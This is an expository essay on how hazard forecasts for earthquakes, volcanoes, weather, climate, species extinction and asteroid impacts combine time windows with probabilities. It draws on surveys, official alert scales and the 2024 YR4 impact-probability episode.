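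That October, about 200 people in six coastal suburbs of southern Wellington answered a postal questionnaire, reported in Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020), *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*. When an aftershock forecast gave figures for both 24 hours and a week, the 24-hour figure reduced the shift in people's expectations towards the end of the window. The shift remained with a second forecast, about a future earthquake, where the near window was seven days and the long one a year.

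The two forecasts covered different events as well as different lengths of time. The first was for an aftershock of an earthquake that residents had just experienced, and the second was for a later earthquake. The near window was a seventh of the first forecast period but only about a fiftieth of the second. A near window of 30 or 90 days might have worked better in the one-year forecast, but we can't tell from this comparison. People who had felt the shaking, or had reacted to it with fear or nervousness, also judged future events more likely.

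Even where the nearer figure stopped people favouring the end of the week, those who rated today and next Sunday as equally likely were badly underestimating today's risk. If the chance of the event is 20 percent in the first day and 30 percent in the first week, a quiet first day leaves a 12.5 percent chance over the remaining six days, or about 2 percent a day. The first day's risk is therefore about nine times that of each later day.

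The same figures also give a non-psychological reason for using the nearer deadline. Given only the weekly 30 percent, a careful reader who assumed a constant hazard would have calculated a 5 percent chance for the first day. The seismologists' figure was four times that, and neither "in" nor "within" would have conveyed the higher first-day chance.

### Volcano scientists and their own volcanoes

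Like readers of forecasts, experts can have trouble relating one time window to another. *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) reports a 2011 survey of scientists at volcano observatories, which monitor volcanoes and advise governments. Each scientist answered questions about a volcano they worked on. They rated the likelihood of a major eruption in the next 3, 30 and 300 years on a seven-point scale, then stated it as "1 chance in" some number. They also gave the number of years within which an eruption was certain, and the number within which it had at least a 50:50 chance.

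Of the 70 scientists whose answers the researchers could compare, 50 (71 percent) contradicted themselves at least once. Nine or ten gave an eruption a higher chance in the next 3 years than in the next 30, which is impossible because the 30 years include the first 3. Donovan and colleagues suggest that these scientists left out the eruption they expected in the first 3 years when they considered the longer period. About half of them made the same mistake on the seven-point scale, so the unfamiliar "1 chance in" format was not the only cause.

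Another 14 gave the same chance for all three periods. That makes sense for those who were certain of an eruption within three years, but most of the 14 were not. Their answers imply that the chance of an eruption does not rise over nearly three more centuries. Many participants in the New Zealand survey did much the same when they gave a single year the rating for a decade. The consistency checks between periods allowed equal answers, so they did not detect this mistake.

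Most of the contradictions were between answers to the two kinds of question. Thirty-one scientists gave a low chance of an eruption in 300 years and then named a much shorter period within which they were certain of one. For example, a scientist might give a 1 in 10 chance of an eruption within 300 years but say that one was certain within 200. Only seven made the opposite error. Eighteen scientists also gave a longer period for an even chance than for certainty.

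The format may have produced some of these contradictions. There is no whole number between "1 chance in 2", which means 50 percent, and "1 chance in 1", which means certainty, so a scientist who believes the chance is 90 percent can't express it exactly. A scientist who rounded down to "1 in 2" could appear to contradict a date given later. But rounding can't explain a contradiction as large as the one between 1 in 10 and certainty.

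Volcano scientists' answers implied more danger when they were asked for a date than when they were asked for the chance of the event within a fixed period. The surveys of AI researchers showed a gap in the same direction. We can't yet tell from outcomes which of the volcano scientists' answers are closer to the truth. Donovan and colleagues point out that they would have missed the discrepancy if they had used only one kind of question.

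The scientists' confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. Depending on how the paper coded its variables, either the less confident or the more confident scientists were somewhat more likely to give chances that contradicted their 50:50 dates. The correlation was only 0.25 in size, and confidence predicted none of the other inconsistencies. The survey was informal and no evacuations depended on the answers, so scientists might take more care in a real emergency.

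### Does the shift delay preparation?

If people think an aftershock forecast for this week will come on Friday, they may put off storing water and securing wardrobes until Thursday. Emma Hudson-Doyle, who led the Cook Strait study, told NZ Herald that people discount the nearest risk and "delay getting prepared or taking actions". Her worry is reasonable, but the evidence that people delay is weak.

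McClure and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to prepare in each interval of the window, and the ratings stayed constant even where the perceived risk rose. Velluppillai adds that people in Wellington rated themselves more likely to prepare than people in Christchurch did, regardless of how well prepared they already were. People may prepare because an earthquake is possible at all, and care little about which decade is most likely. But these ratings measure intentions, and people can easily say they will put together an earthquake kit without doing it.

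The Cook Strait questionnaire also covered the precautions people had taken. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations to prepare after the 2013 Cook Strait Earthquake*, found that residents took fewer new precautions after the second earthquake (magnitude 6.6, 16 August) than after the July one, although many reviewed their earlier ones. Women took more precautions than men and worried more about immediate aftershocks. The researchers related these actions to people's experiences, beliefs and concern, but this does not show whether those who expected an aftershock late in the week also prepared later.

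An agency could test this directly and fairly easily after the next large earthquake by sending some households only the weekly probability and others the 24-hour probability as well. A few days later, it could ask who had stored water or secured the furniture, and when. No published study appears to have done this, so the case for stating the 24-hour figure is based on the information it adds rather than on a proven effect on behaviour.

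## Which fields have given their timing words fixed lengths?

A forecast that gives one probability for 24 hours and another for a week hardly needs a timing word. But people writing emergency plans don't have those figures yet, so they need names for the kinds of forecast they may receive. Seismologists, meteorologists, volcanologists and climate scientists have all assigned lengths of time to such names. The lengths conflict badly between fields, and some are vague.

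### Terms for earthquake predictions

The Southern California Earthquake Preparedness Project, which began in 1980, asked Robert Wallace, James Davis and Karen McNally to propose standard terms for its emergency plans. Their 1984 paper, which Shearer reprints, kept the 1976 definition of a prediction and refined only the part about time.

| Term | Time window |
|---|---|
| Long-term earthquake potential | None; can refer to decades, centuries or millennia |
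| Long-term prediction | A few years to a few decades |
| Intermediate-term prediction | A few weeks to a few years |
| Short-term prediction | Up to a few weeks |
| Alert (a kind of short-term prediction) | Three days to a few weeks |
| Imminent alert (a kind of short-term prediction) | Up to three days |

A statement of long-term potential, such as "a 1 percent chance per year", describes how a fault behaves in general, which may not change for hundreds of years. It doesn't refer to any particular earthquake, so it isn't a prediction. By contrast, one seismologist's estimate of a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield within 30 years counted as a long-term prediction. Wallace and colleagues admitted the line between the two is not always clear. They believed the public would treat any probability above 50 percent for a stated period as a prediction, but cited no survey.

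They explained only the three-day limit. Disaster-response administrators had told them that staying at the highest level of readiness for longer would be difficult.

An early draft also built probability into the definitions. The preparedness project tentatively adopted that draft in December 1981, and California's earthquake prediction council followed in April 1982, but the national council postponed a decision that June. The final version defined the main terms by time alone. Wallace and colleagues said only that the final version reflected some of the national council's concerns. The change is useful because officials would surely want to hear about a 5 percent chance of a disastrous earthquake this week, and the scheme would have had no name for it if "short-term prediction" had also meant "high probability".

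Because "alert" and "imminent alert" sound urgent, Wallace and colleagues wanted scientists to use them only when the probability was high, and to say "short-term prediction" otherwise. They suggested calling a probability of 0 to 10 percent "slight", 11 to 49 percent "moderate" and 50 to 100 percent "high", because journalists had convinced them that many readers don't understand percentages.

The three words apply to a window of any length, so the same fault can be given all three. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of an earthquake is slight for next year, moderate for the next 30 years and high for the next 70. The scale also hides large changes at the low end, because 0.9 percent and 9 percent are both "slight". Wallace and colleagues themselves noted that a scientist would see a rise from 0.9 to 9 percent as a tenfold increase, while the public might still consider 9 percent low.

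The Geological Survey later needed a threshold for warning the public at Parkfield. *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar, 1990) reports that the Survey's top alert level required at least a 37 percent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within three days. If such earthquakes happen about every 22 years, that is roughly a thousand times the usual chance for a three-day period. On the 1984 scale, however, it would have been only "moderate", which was too low for an "imminent alert".

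### Two meanings of "time window"

A ten-year window can mean that the earthquake may come on any day in the next ten years. It can also mean that ten years will pass before the earthquake becomes likely. Wallace and colleagues recommended the first meaning, which suited the state of the science, and thought that seismologists might need the second as their predictions improved. A resident who hears "long-term prediction" could easily assume the second and conclude there is no danger this year. That would be a stronger form of the tendency to expect later dates that the New Zealand surveys found.

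Under the first meaning, a label also goes out of date. In 1984 the national council endorsed the Parkfield forecast as a long-term prediction, with a window that closed at the end of 1992. By early December 1992 only a few weeks remained, so anyone issuing the same forecast then would have had to call it a short-term prediction, even if nothing had changed at the fault. Readers therefore need to know when the forecaster applied the label.

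### "Short-term" in California law

California's Seismic Safety Commission approved the terms in October 1983, and the national council agreed in November 1984 to recommend them to the director of the Geological Survey. Bakun (1987) wrote in *Future earthquakes* that seismologists had largely adopted them.

California's legislature put the long-term, intermediate-term and short-term definitions into law in 1985, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Public Resources Code* (2026). The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code* (2025) still has the 1984 lengths but doesn't define "alert" or "imminent alert". Public.Law's *Public Resources Code section 2803* requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to have a response plan for short-term predictions, including a way to activate the government's response quickly.

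The definition is loose for a legal trigger. "A few weeks" is both the upper limit of "short-term" and the lower limit of "intermediate-term", so an official who receives a prediction for the next six weeks would have to decide which term applies. The law also describes a short-term prediction as covering "a few hours to a few weeks", which, read literally, excludes a prediction for the next hour. Wallace and colleagues had used that phrase in their full definition but wrote only "up to a few weeks" in their summary list.

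In its findings, reproduced in Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025), the legislature said that a reliable warning a few hours to a few weeks ahead could greatly reduce deaths and damage, but acknowledged that earth scientists disagreed about whether such predictions were feasible. Two years after those findings, Bakun reported significant progress on long-term prediction but said that work on the shorter terms had lagged.

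The new vocabulary may have made the field look more successful. In the 1970s, according to Bakun, "earthquake prediction" usually meant a definite warning for the short or intermediate term. Under the 1984 terms, a probability for the next 30 years could also count as a prediction. Bakun attributed part of the optimism in 1987 to revised goals and new definitions. A householder who read about "progress in earthquake prediction" would probably have expected warnings rather than 30-year probabilities.

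Earthquake specialists still use the terms "short-term" and "long-term". According to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, the state's council meets when an event might be a "short-term precursor" of a larger earthquake, and also reviews research on "long-term seismic potential".

### Weather forecasts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has a manual that gives ranges in numbers instead of using "a few" (WMO 2023, updated in 2024).

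| Range | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| Nowcasting | 0 to 2 hours |
| Very short-range | Up to 12 hours |
| Short-range | 12 to 72 hours |
| Medium-range | 72 to 240 hours (3 to 10 days) |
| Extended-range | 10 to 30 days |
| Long-range | 30 days to 2 years |
| Climate forecasting | Beyond 2 years |

An older list, WMO's *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges*, has the same lengths, but not all meteorologists follow them. Keith Browning first defined nowcasting in 1981 as covering "a few hours", and a WMO working group extended it to six hours in 2010. *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019) uses the six-hour definition, and a guide from Tudor Rose allows between 6 and 12 hours. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025), the medium range lasts 15 days, so a forecast for 12 days ahead is "medium-range" there but "extended-range" in the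 WMO's manual.

Meteorologists also use "short" differently from seismologists, to describe how far ahead they are looking rather than how long the window is. A short-range weather forecast starts 12 hours from now, so it doesn't cover the next few hours, whereas a short-term earthquake prediction usually covers the whole period from now until its deadline. Similarly, the WMO's monthly outlook doesn't have to be for the coming month.

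### "Imminent" at six Philippine volcanoes

The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) publishes a separate alert scale, from 0 to 5, for each of six volcanoes. Level 5 means that a hazardous eruption is in progress, and on five of the six scales level 4 is labeled "hazardous eruption imminent". The length of time that "imminent" covers differs from one volcano to the next.

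| Volcano | When a hazardous eruption could come, level 3 | When it could come, level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kanlaon | In weeks | Within hours or days |
| Mayon | Within weeks, if unrest is increasing | Within days |
| Bulusan | In weeks | No length given |
| Hibok-Hibok | Possibly within days to a week | Within hours to days (the scale doesn't call this level "imminent") |
| Pinatubo | No length given | Within hours to a few days, if magma rises faster |
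| Taal | "Imminent", with no length | "Imminent", with no length |

Taal's alert scale calls an eruption "imminent" at level 3, when lakeshore communities facing the vent must leave, and uses the word again at level 4. A strong eruption has already started by level 4, so "imminent" apparently refers to a more violent one. The institute has given a length of time for Taal on other occasions. On 12 January 2020, as a column of steam and ash rose 10 to 15 kilometres, PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 4 and warned in its *Taal Volcano Bulletin 12 January 2020 07 30 PM* (2020) that a hazardous explosive eruption was possible "within hours to days".

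"Imminent" on these scales generally means that a major eruption could come within the period, not that volcanologists expect one. At Kanlaon, level 4 means that a small eruption is under way and "can progress" to a major one. At Pinatubo, slower magma would build a lava dome over a long period instead of causing a major eruption. Psaki meant "imminent" in this weaker sense in 2022, but most of her listeners had no table defining the word.

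The alert can also outlast the period it describes. To avoid needless changes, PHIVOLCS waits at least two weeks after activity at Kanlaon falls below level 4 before it lowers the alert. During that time, the official status remains "hazardous eruption imminent", with a stated period of hours or days. The wait makes sense for safety because volcanoes can go quiet before they erupt, and the Hibok-Hibok scale includes waiting periods to guard against this "lull before the storm". But it also means that a farmer who has left home because of the alert can't count down the stated period from the day the alert began.

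### Near term and long term in climate science

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report defines the near term as 2021 to 2040, the mid-term as 2041 to 2060 and the long term as 2081 to 2100. It has no term for the years from 2061 to 2080.

With fixed dates, readers don't need to know when a forecast was issued, so a projection for the near term means the same in 2026 as it did in 2021. The disadvantage is that the dates cover less of the near future as time passes. In 2039 the "near term" will have about a year left, and a flood planner who wants to know about the next two decades will need a newer report. The IPCC moves the dates when it writes a new report. In the Fifth Assessment Report, the near term ran from 2016 to 2035.

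### "Short-term" across fields

| Field | Nearest named period | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (WMO) | Nowcasting, 0 to 2 hours | 12 to 72 hours | 30 days to 2 years |
| Volcanoes | "Imminent", hours or days at Kanlaon | No standard length | Weeks, in 1983 work on Mount St. Helens |
| Earthquakes (Wallace and colleagues) | Imminent alert, up to 3 days | Up to a few weeks | A few years to a few decades |
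| Climate (IPCC) | Near term, 2021 to 2040 | The near term is the closest equivalent | 2081 to 2100 |

The Mount St. Helens entry comes from Wallace and colleagues, who warned that volcanologists meant weeks by "long-term" while seismologists meant decades. An emergency manager who asked four scientists about an event that may happen six weeks from now could hear four different terms, all used correctly. The meteorologist would call the forecast long-range, the seismologist would probably call it intermediate-term, a volcanologist in 1983 would have called it long-term, and a climate scientist today would call it near-term.

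The definitions of "imminent" vary less. It means within three days for earthquakes, within hours or days for eruptions at Kanlaon, and within 72 hours or 14 days in the palliative-care studies. Russia invaded Ukraine 30 days after Psaki called an invasion imminent, which is longer than any of these definitions allow.

### What sets the cut-offs

The limits of prediction explain part of the weather scale. According to Tudor Rose, small errors in a description of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless, which takes hours for a thunderstorm and about two weeks for the largest weather patterns. ECMWF's 15-day medium range ends close to the two-week limit. In the WMO's scheme, the extended range starts after ten days. Extended-range forecasts usually give averages and compare them with the normal climate, because forecasters can no longer say much about the weather on a particular day.

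These limits change as methods improve. The simplest nowcasts project the movement of rain on a radar screen forward, which works only for a short time ahead. Schmid and colleagues explain that forecasters can reach six hours by combining observations with computer models of the atmosphere. This may be why later definitions of nowcasting cover a longer period, although the WMO's manual still uses two hours. The manual's list includes no reasons for the limits at 12 and 72 hours, which may just be convenient round numbers.

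Volcano alerts depend mostly on how fast the unrest is developing. PHIVOLCS assigns level 4 because of earthquake swarms, changes in gas and faster swelling of the ground. The "days" attached to that level is an estimate based on what those signs usually lead to, which is a good reason to have a separate scale for each volcano. Nobody can observe that an eruption is days away, so that timing isn't part of the test for raising the alert.

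The climate periods are 20 years long partly because averaging over that time smooths out year-to-year swings, which would obscure the climate more in a shorter period.

The three-day limit on "imminent alert" is based on the time people need to respond, which also shaped the California legislature's interest in warnings of hours to weeks. Of these reasons, response time is the easiest to apply to a war or a coup. An embassy can work out how many days it needs to evacuate its staff, but nobody knows how quickly wars and coups develop in general, and forecasters have too few cases to measure how far ahead they can predict them.

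### Did the public learn the definitions?

The best evidence comes from Parkfield. In spring 1988, California mailed a brochure about the earthquake prediction to more than 122,000 households. It gave the time window for the earthquake, which ran to 1993, and explained that a 72-hour warning might follow if instruments detected something. Mileti and colleagues then sent questionnaires to residents of three towns, and hundreds replied.

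Most respondents had heard of the prediction: 94 percent in Coalinga, 86 percent in Paso Robles and 65 percent in Taft, which is much further from Parkfield. But in each town, fewer than half accurately remembered any given aspect of it, such as the magnitude or the probability. Of the points about the short-term warning, they were most likely to recall that one might come and that the media would announce it. One of the points they were least likely to recall was that officials would cancel the warning if 72 hours passed without an earthquake. Someone who doesn't know this rule doesn't know when the warning ends, and is left expecting an earthquake "at any time".

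Residents saw a greater risk of harm before 1993 than in any later period, which shows that they had absorbed the longer period to some extent. The public as a whole may have learned less than the replies suggest, because people interested in earthquakes were probably more likely to return the form. Residents who remembered a 72-hour warning also may not have known that "short-term" means up to a few weeks.

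Some confusion came from the brochure's timing, not its wording. People believed Nostradamus had predicted a large earthquake, and the brochure reached San Luis Obispo County two days before the predicted date. About 100 residents telephoned the county to ask whether an earthquake was really coming.

The press also changes official terms. Wallace and colleagues complained that newspapers had reported the Geological Survey's "notice", "watch" and "warning" as alert stages one, two and three. The Survey replaced the three levels with a single "hazard warning" in 1983, partly because they seemed to confuse officials as well as the public.

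GMA Network's *Meaning of PHIVOLCS alert levels per active volcano* also misreports the Philippine scales. It combines Kanlaon and Mayon in one list, so it gives the timing for Mayon's level 4 as "hours or days" instead of "days", and the radius of Mayon's permanent danger zone as four kilometres instead of six. For Bulusan, it labels level 4 "Hazardous Eruption in Progress", although the official heading is "Hazardous Eruption Imminent".

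The institute doesn't always follow its own table either. On 6 January 2026 it raised Mayon to level 3, for which the table gives "within weeks". In its announcement, it warned of possible explosive activity "within days or weeks" (quoted in Hernando-Malipot, 2026, *Brace for hazardous Mayon eruption; Alert Level 3 raised*). The volcanologists may have had good reason to add "days", but a resident who had learned the official definition would have expected more time.

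## Which scales combine time and probability?

Conservation biologists have a scale for extinctions that combines time and probability, and astronomers have two for asteroid impacts. For aftershocks, the US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes the probabilities themselves, for four fixed time windows. By contrast, the Philippine volcano alerts attach only a length of time to "imminent", and Sherman Kent's bands attach only a probability to "almost certain".

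### Extinction within 10, 20 or 100 years

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by their risk of extinction. Threatened species are "vulnerable", "endangered" or "critically endangered", and a species can qualify for these categories under any of five criteria, A to E. Criterion E defines each category by the probability of extinction in the wild within a stated time.

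| Category | Chance of extinction, at least | Shortest window | Equivalent yearly chance | Yearly chance if a generation lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered | 50% | 10 years | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Endangered | 20% | 20 years | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Vulnerable | 10% | 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The yearly figures assume a constant hazard rate. The last column differs because the windows are longer for species that breed slowly. The window for "critically endangered" is ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and the window for "endangered" is 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer, each capped at 100 years. For a tortoise with a 40-year generation, all three windows last 100 years, and a yearly risk of 0.7 percent is enough for "critically endangered". A mouse with a yearly risk of 1 percent would be only "vulnerable", because its chance of extinction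 in 20 years is 18 percent, just short of the threshold for "endangered".

*Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) defends measuring population declines in generations. Species that breed slowly also recover slowly, so a fixed number of years would understate their risk. This argument is weaker for criterion E, because a calculated probability of extinction should already allow for slow recovery. A better reason might be that slow breeders take longer to rescue, so conservationists need earlier warning.

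Assessors rarely use criterion E because it requires a quantitative model of the species' future, and for many fishes, invertebrates and plants nobody has counted the population. The most widely used criterion is B, which relies on a small range plus signs of trouble such as decline or fragmentation. A species needs to meet only one criterion, and if it meets several, assessors assign the most severe category that applies. Under criterion D, for instance, a species with fewer than 50 mature individuals is critically endangered, whatever a model predicts.

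By 2025, assessors had placed 48,646 of 172,620 species in the threatened categories. A reader who sees one of them called "endangered" can't assume that anyone has calculated a 20 percent chance that it will go extinct within 20 years.

Biologists also can't check the probabilities by waiting. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that a listing may prompt people to protect the species, so its survival doesn't show that the assessment was wrong. Researchers have instead applied the criteria to old data on species that later died out and on related species that survived. The criteria generally put the extinct species in the higher categories, though assessors often interpreted the same evidence differently. In computer simulations, the criteria also identified doomed species well before they died out. These results support the ranking of species, but they don't establish that half of all critically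 endangered species would disappear within ten years if nobody intervened.

People can miscopy even a precise definition. A web page headed *E. Quantitative analysis* gives the thresholds as "less than or equal to" 50, 20 and 10 percent instead of "at least", so by that wording a species in no danger would count as critically endangered.

### The Palermo scale

Astronomers often know the exact day on which an asteroid could hit the Earth, but not whether it will. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the Palermo scale to help specialists decide which asteroids deserve more telescope time. It compares the asteroid with the background risk, which is the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit first:

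Palermo value = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)]

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the impact and T is the number of years until it would happen. E is the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT, and f is the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the impact is as probable as a random one with at least the same energy in the time remaining. At +2 it is a hundred times as probable, and at −2 it is a hundredth as probable.

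A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1 percent, NASA's highest ever for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). An impact would release about 8 megatons of energy, according to R&D World, based on NASA's monitoring system.

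At 8 megatons, f is 0.03 / 5.28, or 0.0057 a year, or about one impact every 176 years. The possible impact was 7.84 years away, so f × T is 0.045. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives about 0.70, and the logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.16. At its peak, the chance of an impact by 2024 YR4 was therefore slightly lower than the chance of an impact by any other object of its size or larger over the same period.

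That result depends heavily on the asteroid's size, which astronomers at the time estimated at 40 to 90 metres. Eight megatons corresponds to a diameter of about 55 metres. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so the same calculation gives about −0.5 for 40 metres and +0.4 for 90.

Readers can't recover the probability from a Palermo value without the impact energy and the impact date. A value of 0 means a 4.5 percent chance of impact for an object like 2024 YR4 with eight years to go, but 0.6 percent for a 1,000-megaton object with 50 years to go. Chesley and colleagues did not intend the scale for the public, but they thought the public should know about values above zero. They thought values between −5 and −3 mattered mainly to professionals.

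The scale also works for extremely remote dates. Chesley's team applied it to the asteroid Eros, using a chance of roughly one in a million that Eros will hit the Earth about a million years from now. An impact would be a catastrophe, but the value is only −3.9. By the scale's formula, the chance that a random object of at least the same energy will hit in that time is a little under 1 percent, about 8,000 times the chance for Eros.

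### The Torino scale

The public version is the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. In NASA's description of the levels, level 0 covers chances that are "effectively zero" and objects too small to do much harm. At level 1, a collision is "extremely unlikely". Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction, and level 4 means the same chance of one that could cause regional devastation. At levels 8 to 10, a collision is certain.

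For an object that could destroy a city, NASA's descriptions include no level between 3 and 8. A 3 percent chance of impact and a 60 percent chance would both be level 3, though a mayor would treat them very differently.

Time doesn't affect the Torino Scale score. Chesley and colleagues complained that a possible impact gets the same score whether it is 90 days or 90 years away. The descriptions of levels 3 and 4 partly make up for this by recommending attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away, but a newspaper that prints only "level 3" leaves this out.

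The Torino scale covers only the next 100 years. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* listed the asteroid 1950 DA with a past Palermo value of +0.17 for a possible impact in 2880, but no Torino level.

The two scales can also rate asteroids differently. Apophis, which is about 335 metres across, briefly had a 2.7 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, slightly less than the peak for 2024 YR4. Its Torino level was 4, only one above that of 2024 YR4. But its Palermo value was +1.07, or nearly 12 times the background risk, compared with 0.7 times for 2024 YR4.

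### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The impact probability for 2024 YR4 rose for more than seven weeks after its discovery, then fell to almost nothing in six days. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from interviews and emails. The Palermo values below are all calculated from the formula with an energy of 8 megatons.

| Date | Chance of impact | Torino level | Palermo value |
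|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 at NASA, 1 at two European centres | −2.0 |
| 28 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.0 |

The first row shows a weakness that Chesley's team described in 2002. The three centres' probabilities were within 20 percent of each other but fell on opposite sides of a Torino boundary, so the centres published different levels. The relative gap was larger at the peak, when NASA gave 3.1 percent, ESA 2.8 percent and the Italian service NEODyS 2.3 percent.

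ESA (2025) described a rising impact probability as an expected result of better data, although it looks like an approaching danger. If an asteroid's possible paths form a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth somewhere on it, the chance of impact is about 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. The next observations will probably show that the Earth is off the line, and the chance will then drop to zero. If the 3 percent is calculated correctly, 97 of every 100 asteroids with that chance should miss.

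The same asteroid later provided another example, a possible impact with the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along a line through the Earth's neighbourhood, where positions between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres correspond to a lunar impact. The last orbit from 2025 gave a position of −269,000 ± 23,000 kilometres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of impact was about 4 percent.

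In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32 and moved the estimate to −280,610 ± 720 kilometres, about 28 standard deviations from the impact zone. If the estimate had landed in the middle of the zone with the same precision, the chance of impact would have risen from 4 percent to about 93 percent. The new data also ruled out any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years.

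Officials found fixed thresholds more useful than either scale. Under an agreement presented at the United Nations, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission if the object is also larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. These thresholds combine size, probability and time without a word such as "imminent".

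2024 YR4 met both sets of conditions. IAWN sent its first real warning on 29 January 2025, but the space agencies decided on 5 February that mission proposals were premature. They planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view and astronomers would have most of the data they could get. This was sensible, because waiting three months used up little of the almost eight years left. If the possible impact had been eight months away, the agencies would have needed to act much faster on the same 1 percent probability. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the warning on 24 February.

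### Aftershock tables

The date of an earthquake can't be known in advance, so USGS forecasts aftershocks for the next day, week, month and year. A table gives the probability of at least one aftershock above each of several magnitudes in each period. Where more than one is likely, the table gives the expected number instead. Each forecast also includes its release time and the planned time of the next update.

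The initial aftershock forecast is based on past earthquake sequences in similar places. Seismologists wait at least 20 minutes after the main earthquake for the estimate of its magnitude to settle. They later adjust the forecast using the aftershocks that occur.

The windows overlap, so adding the probability for the first day to the probability for the week would count that day twice. The probabilities also rise from the one-day window to the one-year window even though the daily risk is falling, which could mislead readers about when the danger is greatest. Readers already tend to expect an event towards the end of a window.

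The following table is an invented example based on the usual rule that the aftershock rate is inversely proportional to the time since the main earthquake. It starts with a 5 percent chance of a damaging aftershock on the second day and assumes that no large aftershock restarts the sequence.

| Forecast issued | Next day | Next week | Next month | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the earthquake | 5% | 14% | 22% | 35% |
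| 30 days after | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 year after | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

Search teams deciding whether to enter a damaged building need the first column. After a year, their risk on any one day has fallen by a factor of about 250, but an engineer planning a year of repairs still faces a 5 percent chance of an aftershock. "An aftershock is unlikely" would be a poor summary for both.

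USGS recommends different formats for different audiences in a 2025 draft, *The U.S. Geological Survey's Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts*. Rescue workers usually need maps and tables as well as text, and infrastructure companies may want longer windows and measures of uncertainty. Broadcasters will probably use the text most. People who have just been through an earthquake should first get a simple message, "Be ready for more earthquakes", and then be told what to do when the ground shakes. Shock can make new information hard to take in, so USGS advises simplifying the message without withholding the numbers.

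The guide also distinguishes a forecast from a prediction, which would give the exact time, place and size of an earthquake. A forecast tells people "what can happen but not precisely what will happen". Wallace, Davis and McNally used "prediction" more broadly in 1984, applying it to a probability within a window of several decades. The guide warns that many languages don't distinguish "forecast" from "prediction", so a translator may have to explain the difference in a full sentence.

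For some earthquakes, USGS adds three scenarios, labelled "most likely", "less likely" and "least likely". In the most likely scenario, all the aftershocks are smaller than the main earthquake. The less likely one includes another earthquake of similar size, and the least likely one includes a much larger earthquake. One of the three must occur, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent. The labels alone only rank the scenarios. They would fit probabilities of 98, 1.5 and 0.5 percent, but also 50, 30 and 20 percent. A hospital would need very different plans for a 20 percent chance of a much larger earthquake than for a 0.5 percent chance.

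### Six years of aftershocks in Canterbury

The earthquake sequence that devastated Christchurch, in New Zealand's Canterbury region, began in September 2010, and GNS Science was still publishing forecasts for it five years later. For the year from 1 October 2015, it gave a 50 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 5.0 to 5.9 in the region, and expected between none and three. No earthquake above magnitude 5 had struck the region since 3 January 2012. On 14 February 2016, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck just off the coast at Christchurch. It brought down parts of cliffs and cut off power but caused no reported injuries.

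The forecast for the next year then rose from 50 to 63 percent, even though an earthquake of the kind forecast had just happened. It rose because a large aftershock sets off more aftershocks of its own. If earthquakes arrive independently, this means that the expected number rose from 0.69 to 0.99, or by a little over 40 percent.

For *Long-term communication of aftershock forecasts*, Wein, McBride and colleagues (2024) held workshops eight months later to learn how people had interpreted such forecasts. A damaging earthquake so late in the sequence had surprised some participants but not others. Those who understood how aftershock sequences behave found it easier to understand. Participants' needs also depended on their experiences of the earlier earthquakes. The researchers concluded that occasional updates from trusted agencies could remind people to stay prepared, and that openness about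 uncertainty could make the forecasts more credible.

A public website had shown a yearly probability of 50 percent for four and a half months when the earthquake struck. Publishing a clear number evidently doesn't ensure that people will remember it or connect it with the shaking when it comes.

The workshops had only 21 participants, three of whom attended as ordinary residents. The others were emergency managers, public health officials, disaster researchers and a national official. Most people from an earlier 2013 study did not return, and some said they had become less concerned about aftershocks. The workshops therefore probably missed the people who had stopped paying attention, whom an agency would most want to reach.

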